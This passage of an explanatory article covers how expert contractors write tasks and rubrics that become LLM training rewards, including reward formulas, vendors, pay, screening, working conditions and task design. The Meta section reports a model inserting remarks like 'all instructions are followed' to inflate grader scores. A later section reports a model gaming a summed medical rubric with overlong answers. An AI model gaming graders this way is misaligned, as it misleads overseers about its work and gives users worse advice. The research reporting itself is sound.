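# Expert contractors who write AI training tasks and rubrics, and whose judgment of success they supply

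## How an expert's criteria become a training reward

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay physicians, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to write training material. Much of this material pairs a task with a rubric. The task is a request to the model, with any files it needs. The rubric is a list of criteria, which are statements about what a good answer contains and avoids. An answer either meets a criterion or does not, and each criterion usually has a weight, the number of points it adds or subtracts. During training, a second language model, the grader model, checks the first model's answers against the rubric, and software turns its verdicts into a single number, the reward. Training then changes the first model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

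The experts are contractors paid by the hour or by the task. A data vendor usually recruits them and sells their work to the developer, the company that trains the model. Developers keep most training rubrics secret, so much of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, or published tests of models. Experts write the rubrics for those in much the same way.

### Reinforcement learning without an answer key

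A language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The developer gives the model a task and has it write several answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sixteen answers per task. Each answer receives a reward. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the software subtracts the group's average from each reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

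The training signal is coarse. According to *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the same adjustment applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, without marking which criterion earned the points. A good passage and a bad one in the same answer therefore both become more likely or both become less likely, and only training on many answers separates them.

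In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute. A script compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Other work has no such script, and Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *RARE*: no program can verify overall quality, an answer has to satisfy several requirements at once, and many different answers may all be good. All three apply to a lawyer's memo or a physician's reply to a worried parent.

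Before rubrics, developers got around this by having people compare pairs of answers and training a separate model to predict which one they would prefer. That method takes a very large number of comparisons, and Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to pick up on surface features like length and formatting. A rubric instead spells out the reasons for preferring an answer. It also generalizes the answer key, since a rubric with the single criterion "the final answer is correct" gives the same 1-or-0 reward used in mathematics. But a person or a model still has to judge whether an answer meets a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly".

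### From the developer's order to the reward

Few developers have described the whole process of turning an expert's criteria into a training reward. The fullest account is Meta's *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which builds a benchmark and a training method from the same kind of material. It covers how well a model follows complicated instructions, not medicine or law, but the division of labor would be largely the same in those fields.

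Meta ordered the work from the vendor Surge and set the task categories. It excluded requests with ambiguous intentions and kept only those on which an existing model failed, so the model's weaknesses, rather than typical requests, determined what the experts wrote about.

Surge supplied the experts. The same expert wrote each request and its rubric of up to 20 criteria, so that the rubric would match what they had in mind. In one published example, the criteria require the response to list five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by how long they take. Other people then reviewed each rubric over several rounds.

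Those criteria have no weights, but the ones in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in law and finance, do. The expert who wrote each criterion also gave it a whole number between -10 and 10, excluding zero. At the end, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreement was 93.9%. This suggests that few criteria were outright mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the second expert would have written the same list, since approving a finished criterion is much easier than thinking of it.

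Training produces too many answers for experts to grade, so a grader model grades them instead. A modest run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used 64 tasks per step, eight answers per task and 300 steps, or roughly 154,000 answers. At Meta, Surge's experts first judged a sample of answers criterion by criterion and wrote down their reasons, and Meta trained a grader model to reproduce those verdicts. The grader's agreement with the experts, measured by F1 score on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728. OpenAI's o3-mini, with no such training, reached 0.723. At both scores, the grader and the experts still disagree on many verdicts. In *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the grader model for a system that writes research reports learned from a stronger model's scores instead of from people's.

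The developer then decides how to combine the verdicts into a reward. He et al. chose an all-or-nothing reward: 1 if an answer meets every criterion, otherwise 0. The model trained this way scored 58.1 on the AdvancedIF benchmark, compared with 53.6 for a model rewarded for the fraction of criteria met. But AdvancedIF also counts only answers that meet every criterion, so the comparison was likely to favor the all-or-nothing reward.

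Early in Meta's experiments, the model began to insert remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which caused the grader model to score its answers too high. Meta then added two criteria of its own to every task, one against odd additions of this kind and one against answers that break off before the end.

Surge's people wrote the requests for the training run, but a model wrote the rubrics. Meta had trained that model on several thousand rubrics written by experts. The experts' judgment therefore affected the reward through two models, one that imitated how they write criteria and another that imitated how they apply them.

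### The usual formula

Most published methods add up weights instead of demanding a perfect score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the standard form:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the grader model marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The numerator adds the weights of all criteria met, including negative weights for faults. The denominator adds only the positive weights, which gives the best possible total. "Clip" means that a result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. The division puts tasks with long and short rubrics on the same scale.

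In one variant, Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults as things the answer avoids, so that every weight is positive. The rubric labels each criterion "Essential", "Important" or "Optional", and the researchers convert these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The rubric's author therefore ranks the criteria but doesn't decide how much more an essential one counts than an optional one.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a parent asks whether a two-year-old with a fever needs to see a doctor tonight. A physician writes five criteria for judging answers, and a model produces two answers, C and D.

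| Criterion | Weight | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about warning signs | +10 | met | not met |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | +7 | met | met |
| Gives the right dose of fever medicine for the child's weight | +5 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Sends the child to emergency care without a reason | -8 | met | not met |
| Points | | 11 | 14 |
| Reward (points divided by 24) | | 0.46 | 0.58 |

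If these were the only two answers in the group, the average would be 0.52, and training would make answers like D more likely. D is calm and accurate but doesn't ask whether this child has any of the warning signs, while C asks but then sends the family to the emergency department unnecessarily.

The penalty for a needless emergency visit determines which of the two answers scores higher. If the physician had set it at -4 instead of -8, C would have scored 15/24, or 0.63, and training would have favored C. At -5, the two would tie. Probably few physicians could say, before seeing any answers, why the penalty should be eight points rather than four.

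The developer's scoring rules also affect what the model learns. Under Meta's all-or-nothing rule, both answers would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. The lower limit can also give different answers the same reward. An answer that used plain language but sent the child to emergency care without a reason would total -6, which the limit would raise to 0, the same reward as an empty reply.

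A sum also lets easy points make up for a serious failure, and there is evidence that models exploit this. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics with the standard formula. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written and the researchers had kept out of training. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

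The researchers then grouped the same criteria, word for word, and gave credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it. That recovered about a third of the loss. Language models did the scoring, not clinicians, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, the trained model gave noticeably different medical advice even though nobody had changed what the criteria said.

### From crowd raters to professionals

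Earlier training relied mainly on people comparing two chatbot answers, which seldom required a professional qualification. A careful reader could usually tell which of two summaries was clearer, and vendors could hire many such readers. But writing down what a safe answer about a feverish child must contain takes medical knowledge. Models also improved until laypeople could no longer find their mistakes in specialist subjects.

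The vendors changed accordingly. Mercor, now one of the best known, began as a recruiting platform and already had a large stock of résumés when it turned to AI training, according to Hadas Gold of CNN in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. The Star reported in *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a day by August 2026. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. CBS News found in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that vendors still hire generalists to review and annotate AI search results.

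Gold's report describes Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now works through Mercor. Chiao draws on real cases and asks the model the kinds of questions patients and doctors ask, including whether a child with a cough or fever should see someone. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write a rubric and use it to grade the model's responses. The model is then trained to get better grades.

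### Training, evaluation and what developers disclose

The same rubric can be used to evaluate a model or to train it. Evaluation leaves the model unchanged, while training uses the scores to change how it behaves. A badly chosen criterion therefore makes an evaluation result misleading, but in training it can give the model a habit that every user encounters. Once a model has trained on a rubric, a high score on that rubric is no longer good evidence of general skill, so researchers keep some tasks out of training.

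A rubric written to test models can be used to train them with very little extra work. HealthBench, OpenAI's public benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, includes rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 of the rest. *Autorubric* (2026) similarly split 402 AdvancedIF tasks, using 80% for training and the rest for validation. The number of validation tasks with perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

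OpenAI (2025) published a guide that shows customers how to turn a criterion into a training reward with a grader model. Its example is the HealthBench criterion that a response should seek additional context to reduce uncertainty, which GPT-4.1 had met in only 9 of 53 cases.

Developers have said less about their own products. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health work, gave a little more detail in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*. Singhal said that a small group of physicians close to the research team turns the wider group's views into "evals and model training data", and that every major stage of training now benefits from the health work. By June, OpenAI's *Improving health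 intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported 700,000 reviewed responses and said that the feedback becomes rubrics, but it presented those rubrics as a way for researchers to measure progress.

These statements show that physicians' judgments enter OpenAI's training, but not whether they enter as rubric rewards, example answers, comparisons between answers or some mixture. An OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's, for *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, that many of the physicians who helped develop ChatGPT Health had also taken part in HealthBench. A good HealthBench score may therefore partly reflect agreement with doctors who advised on the product.

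Other developers disclose different parts of the process. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) credits over 1,000 physicians with helping to "curate training data" for the company's new model, which could mean writing rubrics or only choosing examples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes in more detail how rewards are assigned. Fixed rules determine the reward for reasoning and agent tasks, while a grader model scores general tasks using a separate rubric for each prompt. The paper does not identify who writes those rubrics, and the writers may not be people.

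None of these announcements includes a rubric used to train a released model, the weights of its criteria, or the share of training that depended on rubrics. Contractors can't provide these details either. CBS News found that job postings typically omit the developer's name, and contractors must sign non-disclosure agreements.

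## Recruiting the experts

Developers often order expert work at very short notice. Matt Fitzpatrick, chief executive of the data vendor Invisible Technologies, said in Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* that a client may want 50 experts in computational biology overnight and usable training data within a week. At that speed, a vendor has to judge expertise by things it can check quickly, such as a degree, a license or a job title. Its choice of experts affects which criteria go into a rubric and how many points each carries.

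### The vendors and their workforces

Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, about twice its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Gold cites an analyst at the research firm PitchBook who put the whole market at $17 billion or more.

The vendors' headcounts are harder to interpret. Chief executive Brendan Foody told Fast Company that Mercor's network held over 100,000 physicians, lawyers, engineers and scientists, according to a September 2026 report in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. Two months later, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) put the network at more than five million experts. The larger figure probably includes everyone who has ever signed up. If so, very few of them are writing rubrics in any given week.

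Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to Josh Dzieza's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* (2026), a feature for The Verge based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Surge AI says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. Neither figure shows how many are practicing professionals and how many are recent graduates.

Antonio Casilli, a professor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, thinks highly paid experts take part in a small share of projects, while ordinary workers in insecure conditions do most of the rest, according to Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp AI chi tiền mua chất xám của bác sĩ*, a Vietnamese account of a Bloomberg article. Prolific won't disclose what share of its tasks experts complete. Casilli is talking about data work as a whole, so experts could still be writing most medical and legal rubrics, but no published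 figure shows whether they do.

### Choosing whom to ask

In the earlier example, a parent asks about a two-year-old with a fever. A vendor that accepts only licensed physicians excludes the nurses who answer this question by telephone for a living, and who may put more weight on what a parent can check at home. Some published benchmarks also set entry requirements for experts, including PRBench and GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations.

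Specialty could matter even more. An emergency physician has treated the rare child whose fever turned out to be a dangerous infection, while a family doctor has seen hundreds of ordinary viruses and many parents who spent a night in a waiting room for nothing. One could easily set the penalty for a needless emergency visit at -4 and the other at -8, and in that example the difference reversed which answer training favored. Developers can be very particular about specialty. Dzieza describes how one might decide partway through a chemistry project that it wants only organic chemists, and then everyone else has to leave.

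Long experience has mixed effects. A lawyer with twenty years in practice has seen contracts fail long after they were signed and knows which clauses caused the trouble. But a lawyer who has spent the last ten of those years supervising may no longer draft the kind of memo the task requires, and a junior colleague may know better what a usable first draft looks like. Osvald Nitski, a product manager at Mercor, told Fast Company that Mercor sometimes looks for named individuals because so few people in the world meet its standard. A rubric from such a person may be excellent, but it is very hard to check because almost nobody else is qualified.

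An expert's country matters most obviously in law, where a correct answer in Ohio may be wrong in Ontario, but it also matters in medicine. Where malaria is common, a child with a fever needs a prompt blood test, and a physician who has only worked in Boston may not think to include that in a rubric. Mercor faced a milder version of the problem when it hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humor magazine, to write rubrics for jokes. Foody told Gold that people differ on what is funny, and that the company needed experts who knew how humor varies from place to place.

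A vendor can hire professionals who still practice or those who have stopped. Practicing professionals know the current guidelines and software, but they have less time and their employers may object. Former professionals have more time, though their knowledge slowly goes out of date. Mercor uses both. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* mentions former employees of Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, as well as people who do the work while keeping their regular jobs.

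Apart from the Lampoon case, these effects on rubrics are inferred from how professions work. Vendors don't appear to have published an experiment that gives the same task to different kinds of expert and compares the criteria they write.

### What screening can show

Applicants to Mercor submit a résumé and then talk on camera to an automated interviewer. A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya spoke to Melvin, a male voice that seemed to have read her résumé and asked specific questions about it. Some weeks later she received a job offer, with a contract to sign, a background check and monitoring software to install. A small percentage of applicants also have to share their screens to show their work, according to Katherine Bindley's January 2026 report for The Wall Street Journal, republished by Mint.

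A verified résumé shows where someone has worked, and an interview with good questions can catch someone who can't discuss their own field. Neither gives much evidence of how well a lawyer can spot a missing clause in a model's draft contract, or turn that observation into a criterion that a grader model can apply.

Some interview software apparently scores how candidates speak as well as what they say. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes automated interviewers that record filler words and words per minute, and are designed to rate how logically a candidate thinks based on cadence, enunciation and pacing. Bianet offers no evidence that this works. Such scoring could easily penalize people who pause before answering or speak in a second language.

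Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. This is weak evidence that it chooses well, because a low acceptance rate can result from a large number of applications. Mercor encourages applications by paying $250 for referrals who sign on, and a vendor has little reason to limit the number of interviews when they are automated. Bianet found people with PhDs on Reddit who had failed to get a contract and saw no pattern in who succeeded.

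Tests are more informative when they resemble the work. Nitski said that Mercor now requires software engineers to have either experience in a niche programming language or very strong scores on competitive coding challenges. Those challenges have answer keys, which most rubric tasks lack. In a closer test, candidates would grade several answers with known faults and explain their verdicts. The background check can confirm an identity or expose an invented job, but it doesn't test judgment.

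### License, seniority or a record of good grading

An advantage of a license is that an independent body awards it and can revoke it. A medical license shows that a physician met a minimum standard for treating patients, but writing down what makes someone else's answer good is a different skill, and plenty of good clinicians may be poor at it. Many occupations that vendors recruit from, such as management consulting and software engineering, have no general license.

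Seniority shows that employers or clients have trusted someone for a long time, perhaps because that person brings in business or manages people well. A recruiter can't tell the reason from a job title.

A measured record of good grading comes closest to what the developer is paying for, but someone has to decide what counts as good. If a vendor scores contractors on how often they agree with each other, the one who notices a danger that everyone else missed looks like the worst grader. The real outcome, such as whether the patient recovered, is usually unavailable because the case is invented or the patient is anonymous. Dzieza reports that developers often pause a project to see how a batch of data affects the model. Judging the work this way could reward experts whose criteria are easy for a model to learn from, regardless of what their profession would think of those criteria.

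No published study seems to have tested whether licenses, seniority or test scores predict good grading. Until one does, it is sensible to require a license or its equivalent where one exists. After that, a grading record is more useful than extra years of experience, as long as another expert reads the disagreements before anyone counts them as errors.

### Advertised pay and actual earnings

Pay affects which professionals find the work worth their time. Advertised rates vary widely, even within one profession. The table below combines the ranges Mercor advertises, as Dagens PS reported them, with median advertised rates from *The AI Training Rate Card*, in which the job board AITraining.jobs compares platforms over the four weeks to December 4, 2026.

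| Field | Mercor's advertised range per hour | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110–250 | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $60–150 | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance | $60–180 | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software | no figure | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the gap exists because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the job board found that median pay for law, medicine and finance combined ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

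Press reports mention even higher rates. PYMNTS cites rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics, and Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told Fast Company that some experts earn as much as $500. The median advertised rate across all AI training work is $50, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026).

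Mercor says on its website that its contractors average $111 an hour, up from the just over $85 it reported in late 2025. By its own compilation of salary data, AI trainers across the industry average $31. Contractors' accounts partly support the higher figures. Arshom Foroutan, a physician who has worked through Mercor for a year, said the hourly rate matched a doctor's pay, and Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer, said legal projects start at about $80. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

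An hourly rate doesn't show how many hours a contractor gets. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) notes that listings don't establish how consistently people find paid work. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day. Divided among the 30,000 contractors a day that The Star reported, this is about $133 each, or a little over an hour's work at the average rate. This estimate could be well off, because the figures come from different months and the average may be calculated differently. Still, it suggests that for most people this is a part-time income at best. A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that weekly hours vary from 10 to 40 or more.

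Contractors can also earn less than the advertised rate. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on, and some worked unpaid to meet their targets. Dagens PS cites a Trustpilot review by a contractor who reported losing $3,000 in unpaid work when a platform closed their account over alleged cheating, which the contractor denied. The largest reported gap was for less specialized work. A company advertised at least €26 an hour for labeling data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. No public dataset compares advertised rates with actual payments to physicians or lawyers, so the size of the gap for experts is unknown.

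### Who is likely to be missing

The pool probably contains too few busy professionals. A senior partner at a law firm has little financial reason to work for $60 to $150 an hour. On some projects, tasks also appear without warning and go to whoever responds first, so a surgeon who is operating will miss them. Katya received one offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a video call to start work 45 minutes later. Dzieza found that vendors recruit heavily among educated people who lack enough work, although Fast Company reported that many contractors have full-time jobs in their fields. Both can be true in workforces this large, and the mix may well differ between physicians and screenwriters.

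Some professionals can't take part because of their employers. Banks, law firms and government agencies often restrict outside work, and even where it is allowed, professionals must still protect clients' secrets. There are probably few serving government lawyers or in-house counsel among the contractors, but this is an inference, since nobody has published a count.

There is better evidence on where companies recruit. Mercor told Fortune that 80% of its contractors in 2025 were based in the United States. On December 5, 2026, only 18% of the openings listed on AITraining.jobs accepted applicants from anywhere in the world. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes an essay in the magazine Rest of World in which the Yale researcher Julián Posada compared rates on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour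 to US physicians for evaluating AI answers, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These rates are for different kinds of work, but they suggest that Outlier recruits Americans for their professional knowledge and people in poorer countries mainly for their language. If so, Tanzanian pediatricians are unlikely to help write the rubric for a question about a child's fever, even for a model that Tanzanian parents use.

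People who object to the work are presumably scarce too, though some of them sign up because they need the money. A graphic designer whom Dzieza calls Lindsay did so after losing 85% of her work, a loss she blamed on AI.

### Working conditions that can alter a judgment

Because developers stay anonymous, a physician may not know whether a model is meant for patients or for other doctors, and then has to guess how much an answer should explain. Confidentiality agreements also bar the physician from asking a colleague outside the project about a difficult case. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that the secrecy also weakens contractors' bargaining power, because they can't prove what they have done.

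Projects can end in days. Katya's first one stopped two days after she joined, and the vendor canceled it soon afterward. In a WIRED passage quoted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler described being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Projects often end because the developer tests a batch of data and then wants something different or nothing more. As a result, rubric writers probably seldom learn whether their criteria worked, and probably move on before they get better at writing them.

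Deadlines also tighten. One retail expert in Dzieza's feature had eight hours per task at first, then five, then three and a half, and turned to chatbots for help. Bianet describes a communications specialist whose client cut the time allowed and withheld pay for assignments that ran over. A contractor short of time can still list the facts an answer must contain, but imagining how an answer that looks correct might harm someone takes longer, so the contractor will probably skip that first. No one has measured this effect on rubrics, but some contractors stopped the clock and worked unpaid, which suggests they didn't think the paid time was enough.

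The monitoring software makes this worse. Mercor uses a program called Insightful, which records what contractors do on their computers and prompts them if they stop typing for a few minutes. Contractors can lose pay for time it classifies as unproductive. Much of judging a legal memo is careful reading and thinking, which involve long stretches without typing. Vendors say they need the software to count hours accurately and catch people who use AI to do the work.

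Several contractors also complained that their managers, many of them recent graduates, gave contradictory instructions to experienced professionals. One television producer who asked for guidance received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment," though colleagues who judged wrongly could lose the work.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The company also says it gives as much notice as possible.

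Other contractors are content. Sara Kubik, an attorney with a solo practice, told Bindley that the work was rewarding and useful in slow months. Peter Valdes-Dapena, who lost a job as an automotive journalist after more than 20 years, finds it challenging and says it has improved his own writing. Anu Brixey, a radiologist who takes at most two projects a year, does it to improve patient care, according to Báo Mới. Neither these contractors nor the critics are a random sample. But Kubik and Brixey have other income, while most of the contractors who described the worst pressure depended on the next task. Contractors who can walk away are freer to question a bad instruction or spend an extra hour on a difficult answer.

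### Lawsuits, the Mercor breach and employers' material

Workers have sued several vendors for treating them as independent contractors, who in the United States generally have no right to overtime pay or paid leave. In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, the company and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. According to Infobae, the judge had not given final approval by November 17, 2026. In Texas, *White v. Mercor* alleges that Mercor sets contractors' rates, controls their hours, watches their screens and has deducted hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration. The court ruled on that request on November 12, but the text of the ruling was still unpublished four days later. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reported in July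 on another suit, which concerns thousands of college students and others.

These cases depend largely on how much control the vendor has over the experts' work, which also affects whose judgment a rubric contains. If a vendor dictates methods as closely as the plaintiffs allege, some of the judgment that the developer buys as the independent opinion of a physician or lawyer could be the vendor's. The courts have not yet ruled on the facts.

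In spring 2026, a data breach at Mercor led to at least seven proposed class actions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), plaintiffs claim that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. They also accuse Mercor of training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor said that it strongly disputed the claims, had complied with the law and had acted quickly to remedy the breach. Meta paused its work with the company during an investigation. The breach may have discouraged some of the experts whose judgment would be most useful from taking this work, since a practicing lawyer's screen can show their clients' secrets.

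Contractors who draw on their jobs could also expose trade secrets. Foody acknowledged this risk at a conference in late 2025, citing the volume of work that people submit. A former banker who copies no documents may still reproduce the bank's templates from memory and write criteria that reward their use. The model would then learn one employer's house style as if it were the profession's standard.

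The academic Laura Kittel read Mercor's contract as granting free rights to her past and future papers, and asked for a change. An automated assistant replied by email that the terms couldn't be amended. Mercor told Bindley that the contract covers contractors' existing work only if they choose to use it in a project.

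## Writing the tasks

A task partly determines what counts as success before anyone writes criteria for it. Suppose again that a parent asks whether a two-year-old with a fever needs a doctor tonight. A good answer has to ask about warning signs. If the parent has already said that the child is alert, drinking and has no rash, most of those questions are unnecessary, and the rubric will probably focus on the dose of medicine and when to call back. If a clinic instead asks for a leaflet about fever, the model doesn't have to decide anything about a particular child. Even if the same physician wrote a careful rubric for each version, a model would learn different habits from each.

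### From a real case to a task

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI and its experts wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval is a test, but developers ordering training tasks must take much the same steps.

The researchers first chose which occupations to cover. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and looked in each for the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their work tasks. A language model labeled each work task digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital, weighted by factors including importance and frequency. This excluded mostly physical occupations before any expert joined.

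Next, the expert recalls a real case. GDPval's experts, who had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average, based each task on an actual piece of professional work. This keeps the tasks realistic, but it probably favors cases that ended in a finished document. A lawyer who talked a client out of a lawsuit, for example, may have nothing to submit.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) relied less on memory when they wrote *PhysicianBench*. They adapted its 100 tasks from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question and the specialist reads the patient's record and replies. The records came from a Stanford database that already omits patients' identities. The researchers then shifted dates, changed demographic details and adjusted some clinical values, and physicians checked that the medical meaning had not changed.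 That check is important because small details can change the right answer. The same fever is much more urgent in a ten-week-old baby than in a toddler, so changing a patient's age could invalidate the rubric.

Contractors who work from home rarely have such a database, and they can't hand over their employers' documents. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work, professionals prepared the files from public data or modeled them on files they use in their jobs. This solves the confidentiality problem, though an invented workbook is probably tidier than one that several colleagues have edited over the years.

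Choosing which files to supply also takes professional judgment. About two-thirds of GDPval's tasks require the model to use at least one reference file. A lawyer who attaches the three contracts that matter has already done some of the work, since in practice someone would have to find them among hundreds.

The expert then writes the request. In PhysicianBench, the instruction gives the date, the physician's role, the patient's background, the steps to complete and the documents to produce. Spelling out the steps makes answers easier to compare, but it also means the model doesn't have to plan them.

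Finally, someone has to check that the task can be answered. Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. A third reviewer worked with the expert on revisions. Software also flagged possible problems, such as a task that seemed to need only five minutes, but the experts could overrule it. Expert graders later rated 89% of the tasks as well specified.

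Most reviewers started as task writers, and OpenAI's researchers initially chose writers whose tasks they considered consistently good. This probably made the tasks more uniform, and it gave the researchers' idea of a good task a lot of influence. The review also discourages tasks based on a common situation in professional work, where the file lacks something essential and the professional should go and get it. An expert could write such a task on purpose, but a reviewer might well send it back as incomplete.

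### What GDPval leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes manual work, as well as tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge (what practitioners know but seldom write down), communication with other people, proprietary software or personally identifiable information. The abstract of another version of the paper refers to "digital knowledge-work tasks", which is a fairer description than "real-world economically valuable tasks" alone.

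GDPval's requests also give the model the full context. To see how much this helped, the researchers wrote shorter prompts, averaging 42% of the original length. These left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

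The comparison was probably somewhat unfair to GPT-5, because the professionals whose work was compared with its output presumably knew the full context. The researchers also didn't report how well another professional would have done with the short prompt. Still, managers often leave out these details when they give a colleague an assignment, so a score on the full prompts probably overstates how useful a model would be in an office. GPT-5 is now an old model and its successors may do much better with short prompts, but whoever writes the task still decides how much to explain.

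GDPval's graders compare a model's work with a professional's, so success also depends on who produced the professional version. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM 5.2's work on the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI has published with two versions, one by an expert working alone and one by an expert using AI. The model equaled or beat the AI-assisted experts about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. A grader model made these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts in only 23 of the 32 cases they checked, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

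### The demand for tasks that models fail

Developers have good reason to want difficult tasks. Training favors answers that score above the average of the model's answers to the same task, so a model learns nothing from a task when all its answers earn full marks. Developers also can't use a test to tell which new model is better if every one of them passes it.

Developers and researchers therefore often ask experts for tasks that current models fail. Meta did so for AdvancedIF, and each expert who wrote a task for *GDP.xlsx* started from a piece of work on which leading models had given them unsatisfactory results. The published account of GDPval mentions no such requirement.

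Requiring experts to write tasks that defeat the model also makes the tasks stop resembling ordinary work. A physician will submit the rare case of a child whose mild symptoms hide a dangerous infection, rather than a child with a common virus, because the model already handles the common case well. A model trained on many such tasks could learn that feverish children are usually very ill, and send too many of them to the emergency department. No published experiment seems to have measured this effect, but a developer could reduce the risk by mixing in ordinary cases.

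The other side effect is that the filter collects mistakes. Suppose experts draft 1,000 tasks and 5% of them have a wrong answer key, meaning that the reference answer is incorrect. If models fail all 50 of these and 20% of the 950 sound tasks, the filter keeps 50 faulty tasks and 190 sound ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to 21%:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.19} \approx 0.21$$

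The problem gets worse as models improve. With the same 5% of wrong keys, if a model fails half of the sound tasks, about 10% of all its failures come from wrong keys. If it fails only 5% of the sound tasks, that share rises to 51%, so most of the tasks that seem to expose a weakness in the better model would instead reflect the experts' errors.

A model can pass a faulty task by making the same mistake as the expert or by guessing the wrong key by luck, so assuming that models fail every such task is slightly too pessimistic. In training, the task is wasted if none of the model's answers matches the wrong key, but if one does, training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

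A rubric usually contains many criteria, so one wrong criterion may lower a good answer's score by only a few points. Under an all-or-nothing reward like Meta's, however, a single wrong criterion fails every correct answer.

### Audits of expert-written questions

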